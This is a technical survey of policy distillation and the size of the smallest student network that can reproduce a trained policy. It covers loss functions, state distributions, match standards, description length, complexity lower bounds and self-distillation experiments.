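# The smallest student network that reproduces a trained policy

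## Distillation, network size and why the result is an upper bound

A policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes to an action, or to probabilities over actions. In the cart-pole problem, a standard exercise in reinforcement learning (training by reward), the agent observes four numbers: the position and speed of a cart, and the angle and speed of a pole hinged on top of it. At each step the agent pushes the cart left or right, and it earns a point for every step the pole stays up, to a maximum of 200. In *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network with 38,531 parameters (the numbers set by training) on this task. It scored the full 200 in each of 100 test episodes.

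Balancing a pole probably takes fewer than 38,531 parameters. To find a smaller policy, Dahlin and colleagues ran the network for 750 episodes, recorded each observation and the direction of the push that followed, and fitted decision trees to 148,452 of these pairs. This method is called distillation. It trains a new model, the student, on the outputs of an existing one, the teacher, instead of on rewards or true labels. The observations used to train the student are called the distillation states.

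The name "distillation" comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean's *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They argued that a network's knowledge is its mapping from inputs to outputs rather than a particular set of weights, so a smaller network can hold the same knowledge. In *Policy Distillation* (2015), Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues applied the method to Atari video games, with students as small as about 4% of the teacher's size. The student-size bound is the size of the smallest student that anyone has found to match a policy by some stated standard.

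People look for the smallest student network to help test arguments that training favours simple policies, or policies with simple objectives (what the behaviour is directed at). Such tests need a measure of simplicity, and the teacher's parameter count is a poor one because a teacher may be far larger than its final policy requires.

### What the student copies

The Atari teachers were deep Q-networks. A deep Q-network outputs a Q-value for each action, which estimates the future reward from taking it, and the agent takes the action with the highest value. A loss is the quantity that training reduces, and Rusu and colleagues compared three of them. Suppose the teacher's values in some state are 10.0 for left and 10.1 for right.

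When the teacher's best action is "right", the cross-entropy on that action is −log P(right), where P is the student's probability. It falls as P(right) rises, and it doesn't depend on how closely the teacher scored the other actions.

Squared error adds up (teacher's value − student's value)² over the actions, so the student is trained to copy every value, even though only the highest one determines the action. A student with a smaller error can therefore choose the wrong action. If a teacher outputs 10.0 for left and 10.1 for right, it pushes right. A student that outputs 8.0 and 8.1 has an error of 8 and also pushes right, while one that outputs 10.06 and 10.04 has an error of 0.0072 but pushes left.

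The remaining loss first turns the values into probabilities with a softmax, p(a) = exp(q(a)/τ) / Σ exp(q(b)/τ), where τ is the temperature. It then takes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from teacher to student, Σ p_teacher(a) · log(p_teacher(a) / p_student(a)), which is zero only when the two distributions are identical. At τ = 1, the teacher's target for "right" is 0.525, which barely favors that action. At τ = 0.01, the setting that worked best on Atari, it is 0.99995. A gap of 0.001 between the values would still give 0.525 at this temperature, so the student also learns to give actions nearly equal probabilities when the teacher's values for them are almost the same.

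The choice of loss function matters a lot. Rusu and colleagues found that on the game Breakout, students with the teacher's architecture reached 34% of its score when trained with squared error, 78% with the best-action loss and 95% with KL divergence. Someone using squared error to search for the smallest adequate student would have concluded that even one as large as the teacher was too small.

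Hinton and colleagues had raised the temperature instead, to as much as 20 in one experiment, because an image classifier's probabilities are so peaked that the information in the unlikely classes disappears. Their method becomes squared error on the logits (the raw outputs before the softmax) at very high temperatures, provided the logits are centred on zero, and becomes the best-action loss at very low temperatures. Q-values need sharpening because they are not probabilities. *Distillation Strategies for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) copies a teacher that already outputs action probabilities, and leaves them unchanged. Sharpening is still used for compact controllers, for example in *Practical Policy Distillation for Reinforcement Learning in Radio Access Networks* (2025).

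### The minimum, and what a search measures

For a given teacher π, "the smallest student that matches" has no meaning until four things are fixed: a family F of architectures (say, networks with a certain layout and adjustable widths), a distribution μ over states, an error measure d, and a tolerance ε. Then

N(π; F, μ, d, ε) is the smallest n such that some student f in F with n parameters has average error E[d(π(s), f(s))] ≤ ε for states s drawn from μ.

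N depends on capacity, the set of functions an architecture of a given size can represent, whether or not training finds them. A search instead yields N̂(π; F, μ, d, ε, B), the smallest size at which training with budget B (data, optimisation steps and restarts) produced a student within the tolerance.

N can never exceed N̂. N is the smallest size at which any setting of the weights reproduces the policy, so a successful student of size n shows that N is at most n. This holds whether the weights came from training, luck or hand-building. The only uncertainty is statistical, because the test covers a sample of states. If a student agrees with its teacher on all of 3,000 independently drawn states, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as about one in a thousand, at 95% confidence.

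When a student network fails to match its teacher, a network of that size may still be able to do so, because training may have missed weights that would work. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) distilled a ResNet-56 image classifier into an identical ResNet-56. The teacher's own weights would have made the student a perfect copy, yet its agreement with the teacher stayed far below the 99% that a much smaller network reached on handwritten digits. Stanton and colleagues attribute much of this shortfall to optimisation. Similarly, in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) built a low-complexity solution to an algorithmic task by hand and found that standard optimisers, started from random weights, did not reach it.

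The ResNet case also illustrates the trivial upper bound. A teacher reproduces its own policy exactly, so N is at most the teacher's size, provided F includes the teacher's architecture. A search is informative only to the extent that it finds a student smaller than the teacher. If the search keeps its best result so far, more training can lower N̂, but it doesn't change N.

### Whose states

*How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a teacher can label any state, however it arose, so the distribution μ must be specified. The usual choice is the states the teacher visits. Rusu and colleagues took all their distillation states from teacher play, with 5% random actions mixed in for variety.

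Once the student acts for itself, though, its mistakes lead it to states that the teacher rarely or never reached. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state that a student that errs with probability ε on the teacher's states can incur up to T²ε in extra cost over T steps. With 200 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, that bound is 40, whereas errors that did not compound would add 0.2. Their remedy, DAgger, lets the student act, has the teacher label the states the student reached, and trains the student on all the data collected so far.

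That worst case now looks less typical. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that with the logarithmic loss, a deterministic teacher and one set of parameters for all time steps, the guaranteed upper bound on the shortfall for a given number of demonstrations grows only in proportion to T. Their main analysis assumes that the class of students contains the teacher's policy. This assumption may not hold in a search for the smallest student, because the search is meant to find out whether a smaller network can represent that policy.

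*Distilling Policy Distillation* (Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues, 2019) compares choices of training states by distilling teachers in a thousand random grid worlds. Training on the states the teacher visited gave the closest match on those states but not elsewhere. Training on the student's own states recovered the teacher's return, the total reward a policy collects, in about a third of the steps. Training on uniformly drawn states gave the best match over the whole grid, but it was roughly ten times slower than using the student's own states and is infeasible in large environments. The poor match outside the teacher's states gets worse when the teacher is nearly deterministic, because it visits so little of the world that most of its policy never appears in its own play.

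The same network can therefore count as big enough or too small depending on μ. Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Evaluation of Capability Loss and Recovery in Compressed Driving Policies*, cut a simulated driving policy from 73,986 parameters to 6,210 and then distilled the original into the smaller network. When the distillation states came only from the hardest of the five test courses, the student completed every episode on the two courses with stop signs and none on the other three. When the states came from all five courses, with the same loss and training budget, it passed all five tests.

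Other training choices can affect the result more than whose states are used. In language-model distillation with students of up to 1.5 billion parameters, *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) attributes substantially more of the variation to the learning rate and to the direction of the KL divergence (teacher to student, or the reverse).

### Equal return, equal actions, equal probabilities

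The biggest choice in defining the error measure d is what counts as a match. The loosest standard is equal return, meaning the student scores as well as the teacher. A stricter one is equal actions, measured by agreement, the share of tested states in which student and teacher choose the same action. The strictest is equal action probabilities, for which Stanton and colleagues use the KL divergence averaged over the test inputs.

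If a policy always picks its top-ranked action and the student must match it exactly on every state the policy can reach, then equal probabilities imply equal actions, and equal actions imply equal return. Neither implication holds in reverse. The smallest network that matches the policy's return is therefore no larger than the smallest that matches its actions, which is no larger than the smallest that matches its probabilities.

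Cart-pole shows how wide the gap may be. Dahlin and colleagues report that the smallest decision tree with a mean score of 200 had 6 parameters, while the network had 38,531. The tree, which consists of three threshold tests, proves that *some* policy with a perfect score fits in 6 parameters. The network's policy may not fit, because the network may push differently from the tree in any number of states where the difference doesn't lower the score.

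A student's score can show that it is not an exact copy of its teacher. One Atari student scored 55% higher than its teacher on Q\*bert, and Stanton and colleagues observe of classifiers that a perfect copy cannot outperform the original. Rusu and colleagues report scores but not action agreement, so their network sizes bound the complexity of some policy that plays about as well as the teacher. A student's score can also fall as it copies its teacher more closely. When Czarnecki and colleagues corrupted a teacher's choices in a quarter of the states, students trained to clone it first gained return, then lost it as they reproduced the errors more exactly.

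When the tolerance is above zero, even matching the teacher's actions does not guarantee matching its return. Among the compressed driving policies of Irfan and colleagues, one drove through stop lines although it scored better on action similarity than a sibling that did not. Another passed every driving test but would have failed the similarity check. A bound on student size therefore means little unless it comes with the standard used to judge a match.

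### From parameters to bits

A parameter can hold many bits or few, so a parameter count does not measure information. A better measure is description length, the number of bits needed to write a model down so that it can run again. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) takes the simplest method, 32 bits per parameter, as its baseline. The smallest Atari student has 61,954 weights, so it takes 61,954 × 32 ≈ 1.98 million bits. Rounding each weight to 8 bits would reduce this to about 0.5 million, but that figure is valid only if a new test shows that the rounded student still matches the trained policy.

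The driving policy's 6,210-parameter student passed every test at 32 and 16 bits. At 8 bits it failed both stop-sign courses because it stopped correctly at the line but never moved again. The original large policy still passed when rounded to 8 bits. A smaller network may therefore need more bits per weight, but here the student still needs far fewer bits in total, with 99,360 at 16-bit precision against 591,888 for the large policy at 8-bit precision.

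The weights also can't be used without knowing the network's architecture, so a complete description has to include it. Blier and Ollivier assume that sender and receiver have agreed on the architecture in advance, and *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) makes the same assumption. For the Atari student, describing the architecture adds only a few layer widths and the code that runs the network, which is the same for every student in the family. For tiny students, it can make up most of the description. The 8-bit driving policy took up a larger file than the 32-bit version because the data describing the network's structure outweighed the savings on 6,210 weights.

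A policy can be described by a network's architecture and weights, but much shorter descriptions may exist. For example, a program that rebuilt the simulator and repeated the teacher's training run with the same random seed would reproduce the teacher exactly, and it might be shorter than the file of weights. The Kolmogorov complexity K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes the function f. A student's description length is therefore an upper bound on K for the student's own function. It is an upper bound for the teacher's function only if the student matches the teacher exactly on every input, not just on the tested states.

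No algorithm computes K in general, and its value depends on the programming language, though only by a bounded amount. Any program in language A will run in language B with an interpreter for A, written in B, in front of it, so K_B(f) ≤ K_A(f) + c, where c is the length of the interpreter and does not depend on f. Shaw and colleagues caution that such a constant becomes negligible only for complex objects, and a cart-pole tree with six parameters is far too simple for that. If two policies differ in length by less than the constant, changing the language can reverse which one counts as simpler.

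## What can be proved about the smallest network

Ruling out a smaller student requires a proof that no setting of its weights reproduces the policy, because a search can fail even when a working setting exists. Such proofs exist for a few simple architectures and for some decision problems.

### Exact copies of a network with one hidden layer

Take a network with a single input x and one layer of h hidden units. Each unit multiplies x by an incoming weight b, adds a bias c and applies the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The network multiplies each result by an outgoing weight a and adds everything up, along with an output bias d:

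f(x) = d + a₁ tanh(b₁x + c₁) + … + a_h tanh(b_h x + c_h).

That makes 3h + 1 parameters. *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) defines the rank of such a network as the fewest hidden units that can compute the same function f on all inputs. Rank is therefore the true minimum N for this family, counted in hidden units, with a tolerance of zero and every real number as a test state.

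Computing the rank is easy because of a theorem that Sussmann proved in 1992. A network of this kind can lose a hidden unit without changing its function if and only if at least one of four conditions holds:

- A unit's outgoing weight is zero, so the unit contributes nothing.
- A unit's incoming weight is zero, so the unit contributes a constant that the output bias can absorb.
- Two units have the same incoming weight and the same bias. One unit with the sum of their outgoing weights can replace them.
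- Two units have exactly opposite incoming weights and exactly opposite biases. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), one unit with the difference of their outgoing weights can replace them.

Farrugia-Roberts turns these conditions into a compression algorithm. Here it is at work on a network with five hidden units and d = 0:

| Unit | Outgoing weight a | Incoming weight b | Bias c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
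| 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | −1 |
| 5 | −4 | 2 | −1 |

Unit 2 always contributes 3 tanh(1) ≈ 2.285, so the algorithm deletes it and sets d to 2.285. Unit 3 is the mirror image of unit 1, and the two merge into one unit with outgoing weight 2 − 1 = 1. Units 4 and 5 also merge, but their outgoing weights add up to zero, so the merged unit goes too. What remains is

f(x) = 2.285 + tanh(x + 0.5).

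The network has shrunk from 16 parameters to 4. None of the four conditions applies to the last unit, so the rank is exactly 1. The algorithm is fast even for large networks because most of its work is sorting the units to put matching ones together.

Copying a policy may take even fewer hidden units than copying f. Suppose the network controls a cart and pushes it right whenever f(x) is positive. Since f(x) always lies between 1.285 and 3.285, the network always pushes right, and an output bias with no hidden units would give the same actions. The rank is therefore only an upper bound on the number of hidden units needed to match the policy's actions.

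### Networks that are almost redundant

Trained weights rarely satisfy the four conditions exactly, but training may leave two units so similar that a small change would let them merge. Farrugia-Roberts defines the proximate rank at radius ε as the lowest rank among all networks whose weights and biases each lie within ε of the original values.

A greedy algorithm gives an upper bound on it. The algorithm first deletes units whose incoming weight is within ε of zero, then sorts the rest into groups, one unit at a time. A unit joins a group if its incoming weight and bias are both within ε of those of the group's first member, after a change of sign where needed. Otherwise it starts a new group. The algorithm then merges each group into one unit, or deletes the group if small changes to its outgoing weights could make them sum to zero.

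The algorithm's count can exceed the proximate rank. If ε is 0.01 and two units have equal biases, outgoing weights of 1, and incoming weights of 1.00 and 1.02, the algorithm counts two groups because the incoming weights are 0.02 apart. But moving both incoming weights to 1.01 would let the units merge, so the proximate rank is 1.

A better grouping would fix this example, but Farrugia-Roberts proved that no efficient algorithm solves every case unless P = NP. Deciding whether the proximate rank is at most r is NP-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check. The proof converts a logical formula into a network whose units fit into r groups only if some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula.

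This result concerns the worst case, and the networks that produce it are contrived, with units placed precisely between possible groupings. Farrugia-Roberts compares the problem to k-means clustering, which is also NP-complete even though a simple algorithm often does well on real data.

The theorem also concerns a narrower question than the search for a small student. A small student may exist even when no low-rank network has weights close to the teacher's, because two networks with very different weights can compute nearly the same function, and a student has to match its teacher only on certain inputs. If the greedy algorithm does find a low-rank network, that network still needs to be tested as a student, because ε limits the change in the weights but not in the outputs.

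### A simple problem whose best policy has thousands of pieces

For policies, there are decision problems in which every good policy is complicated. Dong, Luo and Ma (2020), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, constructed one whose state s is a single number from 0 up to 1. There are two actions:

- action 0 moves s to 2s mod 1
- action 1 moves s to 2s + 2^(−H) mod 1

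"Mod 1" means dropping the whole-number part. Each action is a function of s with at most three straight pieces. The reward is 1 if s is at least ½ and 0 otherwise, and action 1 slightly reduces it, by 2(γ^(H−1) − γ^H). The discount factor γ multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t, and H = 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter.

The problem is easiest to follow in binary. Doubling a number shifts its binary digits one place to the left, and the reward depends on the first digit. Adding 2^(−H) changes digit H. For example, if H = 4 and s is 0.01010 in binary (0.3125), action 0 gives 0.1010 and action 1 gives 0.1011. After three more doublings, the extra 1 becomes the first digit and produces a reward.

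An agent should therefore incur the fee whenever digit H of the next state would otherwise be 0. That digit is digit H+1 of the current state s, so the optimal policy takes action 1 exactly when digit H+1 of s is 0. With H = 10 and γ = 0.9, the fee is about 0.077, and the resulting reward ten steps later has a discounted value of 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349.

Digit H+1 alternates between 0 and 1 as s increases, so the optimal policy has 2^(H+1) pieces. For H = 10, it has 2,048 pieces, and the action changes at each of the 2,047 boundaries between them.

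Dong and colleagues proved that any policy that earns at least 92% of the optimal return needs a number of pieces that grows exponentially with H. A policy with few pieces keeps the same action across most intervals of width 2^(−H). The optimal action changes halfway through each of these intervals, so the simple policy is wrong on half of it. Doubling keeps the states spread almost evenly, so the agent can't avoid the states where it is wrong. The proof counts the mistakes in half of the intervals, which make up about ¼ of the states. Each mistake lowers the discounted reward by more than 0.366, and ¼ × 0.366 is about 9% of the most that any policy could earn.

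The constants in this proof hold only for H above 500, so the theorem gives no number for H = 10. The remaining 8% also matters less than it may seem, because a policy with a single piece already gets 79% of the optimum at H = 10. An agent that always takes action 0 earns ½ per step on average, or 5 in total, while the optimal return is 6.36. As H grows, this policy's share falls towards 73%, so the number of pieces needed becomes exponential somewhere between 73% and 92% of the optimum.

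### Width against depth

Suppose the student has one hidden layer of d units that compute relu(z) = max(0, z), and it takes action 1 when its output is positive. The output then has at most d + 1 straight pieces, each of which crosses zero at most once. To reproduce the 2,048-piece policy, the output must cross zero 2,047 times, so d must be at least 2,046. A student with 2,047 units is enough, because they can produce a zigzag with one unit for each of its 2,046 turns and one to set its initial slope.

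A network with L hidden layers of d units can have as many as (d + 1)^L pieces, so for two layers, counting pieces rules out only widths below 45.

A deep, narrow student can exploit the repetition in the problem. Digit 11 of s becomes the first digit after ten doublings, so ten copies of the doubling map followed by a comparison with ½ are enough. The exact map jumps from 1 to 0 at ½, whereas a relu network is continuous, so the student has to replace the jump with a steep ramp of width δ:

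D(x) = 2 relu(x) − (1/δ) relu(x − ½ + δ) + (1/δ) relu(x − ½).

Each layer computes 2x when its input x is below ½ − δ, and 2x − 1 when x is ½ or more. This takes three units per layer, so ten layers use 30. If the tenth layer's result is y, the network outputs ½ − y, which is positive when digit 11 is 0, as the policy requires.

The student can err only on states that land on the ramp during one of the ten doublings. Those states lie in strips just below the multiples of 1/1024, and the widest strip, just below ½, has width δ. If s is uniformly distributed, each doubling puts a fraction δ of the states on the ramp, so the student errs on at most 10δ of them. With δ = 0.0001, that is at most one state in a thousand, but it requires weights as large as 10,000.

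The student can avoid the ramp by folding the interval instead of cutting it. The map T(x) = 2 relu(x) − 4 relu(x − ½) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1, without a jump. Applying it eleven times produces a wave with 1,024 peaks. If the student first adds 1/4096 (a quarter of a wavelength) to s, the wave is above ½ exactly where the policy's action is 1.

| Student for H = 10 | Hidden layers | Hidden units | Parameters | States it can get wrong |
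|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wide layer | 1 | 2,047 | 6,142 | ties at the boundaries |
| Repeated doubling | 10 | 30 | 118 | strips below multiples of 1/1024 |
| Repeated folding | 11 | 22 | 67 | ties at the boundaries |

The same policy thus needs about 6,000 parameters in one family of networks and at most 67 in another. These results don't rule out a deep network with fewer than 67 parameters.

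Training may not find the deep solutions. Dong and colleagues tried a related design, with layers that imitate step-by-step planning, and found it hard to optimise even on a toy problem. Experiments are needed to find out how often training recovers a known small network.

The size of the smallest student also depends on the test states. Each optimal action makes digit H of the next state a 1, so after H steps the first H digits are all 1s. With H = 10, the teacher then stays in the top 1/1024 of the range, where its policy switches only once, at 1 − 1/2048. A student with no hidden units could match the teacher there but would fail badly from a random starting state.

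Complicated optimal policies also occur in problems that weren't designed to produce them. Dong and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with H = 10 and at most four pieces per action, and the optimal policy had more than 100 pieces in 8.6% of them. When they added more fluctuation, the optimal policy had more than 1,000 pieces in 68.7% of the problems.

Dong and colleagues trained deep Q-networks with up to 16,384 units in the hidden layer on one of these problems, and none came close to the optimal return. They attribute this to a lack of expressive power. That explanation can apply only to the values, which had about 40,000 pieces. The optimal policy had 765 pieces, so a single layer of about 765 units could represent it. A student trained on the actions of an optimal teacher might therefore succeed with a much narrower network.

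Dong and colleagues found no such barrier in standard simulated-robot tasks, since large enough networks reached the best known scores. They suggest that the size of the weights may be a more informative measure there than the number of units.

### Policies too large for any depth

Depth made a small student sufficient in the digit problem. *A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics* (Allender, Arora and colleagues, 2002) describes factored decision problems in which depth probably can't help. In a factored problem, the state is a list of variables, the next value of each variable depends on only a few of the current ones, and the reward is a linear function of the variables. A set of small probability tables describes the whole environment.

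The construction uses a game between two players whom complexity theorists call Arthur and Merlin. Arthur can flip a coin but has limited computing time. Merlin has unlimited computing power and tries to convince Arthur that a statement is true. In the decision problem, the state is the content of Arthur's memory and the agent's actions are the bits that Merlin sends. The agent earns a reward only if Arthur accepts, so the optimal policy sends the bits that give Merlin the best chance of convincing Arthur.

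Games of this kind exist for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. If small circuits could always play Merlin well, a small circuit could solve any PSPACE problem by simulating the game many times and checking whether Arthur ever accepts. Most complexity theorists believe that some PSPACE problems have no polynomial-size circuits, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, for infinitely many problem sizes no polynomial-size circuit comes within a polynomial factor of the optimal return. Circuits can simulate neural networks, so the same limit applies to networks of any depth, provided their weights have a reasonable number of digits.

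Here, no small network for a good policy exists. This is a stronger claim than saying that good policies are hard to find. A three-colouring of a graph, for example, can be hard to find but is still short to write down.

However, there is a short program that contains the description of the environment and an instruction to search every possible continuation and choose the best action. It would take an enormous time to run, but running time does not count towards Kolmogorov complexity. A policy can therefore have low Kolmogorov complexity and a very simple reward even when no network of practical size can carry it out. Any inference from a policy's size to its objective has to account for this gap.

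These theorems limit how well a network of a given size can perform. If a small student exactly copies a teacher on one of these hard problems, the teacher must be far from optimal too.

### Values can be harder than actions

Lower bounds on Q-values don't carry over to policies. *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) gives an example in which the state is a string of n bits, each action flips two bits of the agent's choice, and the agent is rewarded when all the bits are 0. Flipping two bits never changes whether the number of 1s is odd or even. The agent can reach the reward only if that number is even, so a state's optimal value reveals its parity. Circuits built from AND, OR and NOT gates with a fixed number of layers need exponential size to compute parity. The paper extends this result to a broad family of problems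 whose rules are simple but whose optimal values are hard to compute.

The best action in the example is much easier to compute than the Q-values. The agent should flip the first two 1s, and once all the bits are 0 it should pick the same bit twice, which changes nothing. If the number of 1s is odd, no action ever leads to a reward, so every choice is optimal. A small circuit with a fixed number of layers can find the first two 1s. Training a student with squared error on the Q-values therefore requires it to solve a harder problem than copying the actions would.

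The theorem is also about logic gates, and neural networks have an advantage in computing parity because one unit can add up all the bits. A single hidden layer of about n ReLU units can compute the parity of n bits by turning their sum into a zigzag that alternates between 0 and 1.

Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, prove results directly for neural networks, and for policies as well as values. They base some problems on 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a list of three-part conditions. Representing the optimal policy for these problems is NP-complete, and networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial width can't do it, given standard conjectures. In another family of problems, such networks can represent the optimal policy but not the optimal values. So knowing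 that an environment has simple rules isn't enough to determine how large a student has to be.

### Controllers that vary smoothly

Engineers often copy model predictive controllers, whose policies are far better behaved. Such a controller plans its next several inputs by solving an optimisation problem, applies the first input and then plans again. A network that imitates the controller does not have to solve this problem at each step. *ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control* (Li and You, 2026) calculates a sufficient network size for linear systems whose states and inputs have fixed limits.

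Their bound depends on how sharply the controller's input varies with the state. Let L be the steepest rate of change (the Lipschitz constant), ε the largest error allowed in the input, and n the number of state variables. Two whole numbers w and ℓ, which set the network's width and depth, are large enough if

w² ℓ² log₃(w + 2) ≥ (C · L / ε)ⁿ,

where C depends on the number of state variables and inputs and on the range of each. Only the ratio L/ε matters, so a controller that is half as steep needs no larger a network than one with twice the allowed error. Because of the exponent n, precision is expensive in systems with many variables. At a fixed width, halving the error multiplies ℓ by 2^(n/2), which is 64 for a system with twelve variables.

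The digit policy is consistent with this. Its action jumps between 0 and 1, so L is infinite, and even a smoothed version would have to change from one action to the other within a distance of about 2^(−H). But steepness alone doesn't determine how large the network must be, since the folding network needed only one extra layer each time the steepness doubled.

Li and You give the example of a mass on a line, where the state is its position and speed and the controller applies a limited force. The controller's policy has 115 linear regions, L is 1.41 and the allowed error is 0.0078. The right-hand side of the inequality is then 2.16 × 10¹². One network that satisfies it is 666,000 units wide and 2,223 layers deep, with about 10¹⁵ parameters.

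They then trained a network with three hidden layers of 8 units, or 177 parameters, and used an exact optimisation method to prove that its error stays below 0.00091 everywhere in the controller's operating region. This gives a better bound on student size than testing sampled states could, because it covers every state in the region. The general formula therefore overestimated the necessary size by a factor of more than five trillion.

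The sufficient network size depends on the error standard here too. A controller can tolerate larger errors far from its target, so Li and You also let the allowed error grow with distance from the target. As the controller is required to bring the system closer to the target, the sufficient size grows as a power of the precision if the allowed error is constant, but only as a power of the precision's logarithm if the allowed error grows with distance.

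### Using a small copy to bound a large network's error

A simple copy can also help prove a limit on the original network's error on new data. Such a limit, called a generalization bound, is calculated from a network's performance on the training data and some measure of its complexity. For large networks, these bounds are usually too large to be useful. *Generalization bounds via distillation* (Hsu, Ji and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an image classifier whose error on new data exceeded its training error by at most about 0.1, while standard methods gave a limit of 10¹⁵ for that gap.

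Their remedy is to distill the large network f into a simpler network g and to carry g's guarantee back to f. Write f_y and g_y for the probabilities that the two networks give to the correct label y. If f picks a wrong label, then f_y is at most ½, so 2(1 − f_y) is at least 1. And 1 − f_y is at most (1 − g_y) plus the distance between the two networks' outputs. Averaging over the data gives

error rate of f ≤ 2 × (average distance between f and g) + 2 × (average of 1 − g_y).

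If the average distance is 0.01 and g gives the correct label a probability of 0.97 on average, f errs on at most 8% of inputs.

Both averages are over new data, so Hsu and colleagues have to estimate them from samples. The term for g needs labelled examples, but g is simple, so the training set gives a good estimate. The distance term involves the complicated network f and would need far more data, but the data doesn't need labels because the term only compares two outputs. Hsu and colleagues can therefore generate as many artificial inputs as they like. They generate half uniformly at random and half by adding noise to training examples.

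The artificial inputs have to cover the places where real data occur. Hsu and colleagues prove that the inputs do this if the data's distribution is smooth enough, but when inputs have many dimensions, the guarantee improves very slowly as examples are added. The correction term shrinks no faster than n^(−1/(2+d)) for n examples with d dimensions. For 60,000 images of 784 pixels, that factor is still 0.99.

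In this work, a "simple" copy means one with small weights. The student starts with the same architecture and weights as the teacher, and training then shrinks the weights while keeping the outputs close to the teacher's. During training, the calculated bound fell by a factor of about 10¹⁰ while test error barely changed. The bound is still near 10⁵, so it guarantees nothing about the error rate, which can't exceed 1.

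The comparisons between networks are more useful than the absolute numbers. Hsu and colleagues trained classifiers with layers of 64, 256 and 1,024 units on handwritten digits. They measured how far the correct label's score exceeded the highest score among the other labels, relative to the network's calculated complexity. The three networks differed widely on this measure before distillation and were nearly identical after it, so the copies' complexity had little to do with the size of the teachers. When they shuffled a quarter of the training labels, which makes the function harder to fit, the measure after distillation was much lower. A good measure of a policy's complexity should likewise depend on the function and not on the size of the network that computes it.

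*On the Generalization of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) bounds the student's generalization gap using the teacher's gap and a measure of how far the student's training process differs from the teacher's.

Hsu and colleagues' theorem would need more work before it applied to an agent. It assumes that training and test examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution, whereas the states an agent sees depend on its own actions.

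## Experiments where a sufficient student size is known

A student with the same architecture as its teacher is large enough to copy it exactly, so a poor match can't be due to the student's size. Experiments with such students show how far a measured bound N̂ can exceed the true minimum N.

A student may match its teacher poorly because training fails to fit the teacher's outputs even on the distillation data, which Stanton and colleagues call an optimisation problem. The student may also fit those outputs but differ from the teacher on new inputs, because many functions give the same answers on the distillation data. Stanton and colleagues call this an identifiability problem, and more data should reduce it. Measuring agreement on both the distillation data and new data can show which problem occurred.

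### Copying a network into itself

Stanton and colleagues began with an easy case, a five-layer network called LeNet-5 that classifies the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset. They trained the teacher on 200 images, and it labelled only 84% to 86% of new digits correctly. They then trained a student with the same architecture on the teacher's outputs for 60,000 digits and up to about 700,000 other handwritten characters. With enough of the extra characters, the student chose the teacher's label on more than 99% of test images, including nearly all of those the teacher got wrong.

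The same method failed on ResNet-20, a 20-layer network that sorts small photographs into 100 classes (the CIFAR-100 dataset). Stanton and colleagues first replaced the network's batch normalisation, which stores running averages during training and so can make two networks with the same weights give different answers. With the replacement, networks with the same weights always give the same outputs.

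After 300 epochs (passes through the training images), the student agreed with its teacher on 78.95% of those images. After 5,000 epochs it agreed on 83.3%. The longer runs also left out weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which may explain some of the gain. Going from 1,000 to 5,000 epochs added only about two percentage points. Even at that pace, full agreement would take more than 30,000 further epochs. Adam, another common optimiser, did worse.

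To test whether the starting point was to blame, Stanton and colleagues started some students part of the way towards the teacher. If θ_t stands for the teacher's trained weights and θ_r for random ones, the student began at

λθ_t + (1 − λ)θ_r.

With a mixing weight λ of 0.25 or less, the head start didn't help, and the student still disagreed with its teacher on many images. At λ = 0.375, agreement jumped to nearly 100%. Training reached the right solution only when it started nearby.

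Starting the student from the teacher's initial weights made no difference. Over ten runs, these students agreed with the teacher on 77.1% of test images, compared with 77.2% for students that started from random weights.

If a search for the smallest student required 95% agreement on the distillation data, a network of exactly the teacher's size would fail when trained with this method. Every smaller network would probably fail too, including any that could represent the teacher's function. The bound would stay at the teacher's size, however simple the function was.

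### More varied data helps the copy and hurts the fit

Many functions can fit the same distillation data, so adding data should bring the student closer to its teacher. Stanton and colleagues tested this with the larger ResNet-56 by adding up to 50,000 generated images. As they added more, agreement on test images rose but stayed below 80%, and agreement on the distillation data fell to 95%.

Stronger changes to the data had a larger effect. When they randomly rotated, flipped and recoloured the training photographs all at once, a student agreed with its teacher on just 60% of the images it trained on. But when the teacher was an average of five networks, these combined changes gave better agreement on test images than some milder changes that were easier to fit. Mixing in random noise or photographs of house numbers, however, lowered both accuracy and agreement.

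A broad sample of distillation states specifies the teacher's behaviour more completely, but it also makes each student harder to train. A small student may then fail even though it has enough capacity to reproduce the policy.

### How much of the agreement is copying

Two good classifiers often agree even if neither has copied the other. If one is right on 75% of inputs and the other on 95%, they must agree on at least 70%. To allow for this, Stanton and colleagues trained a second student in the same way on the outputs of an unrelated teacher, then compared both students with the first teacher. In many of their tests, the second student agreed with that teacher nearly as often as its own student did. Agreement of around 85%, typical of their best results, may therefore be due more to both networks being accurate than to copying.

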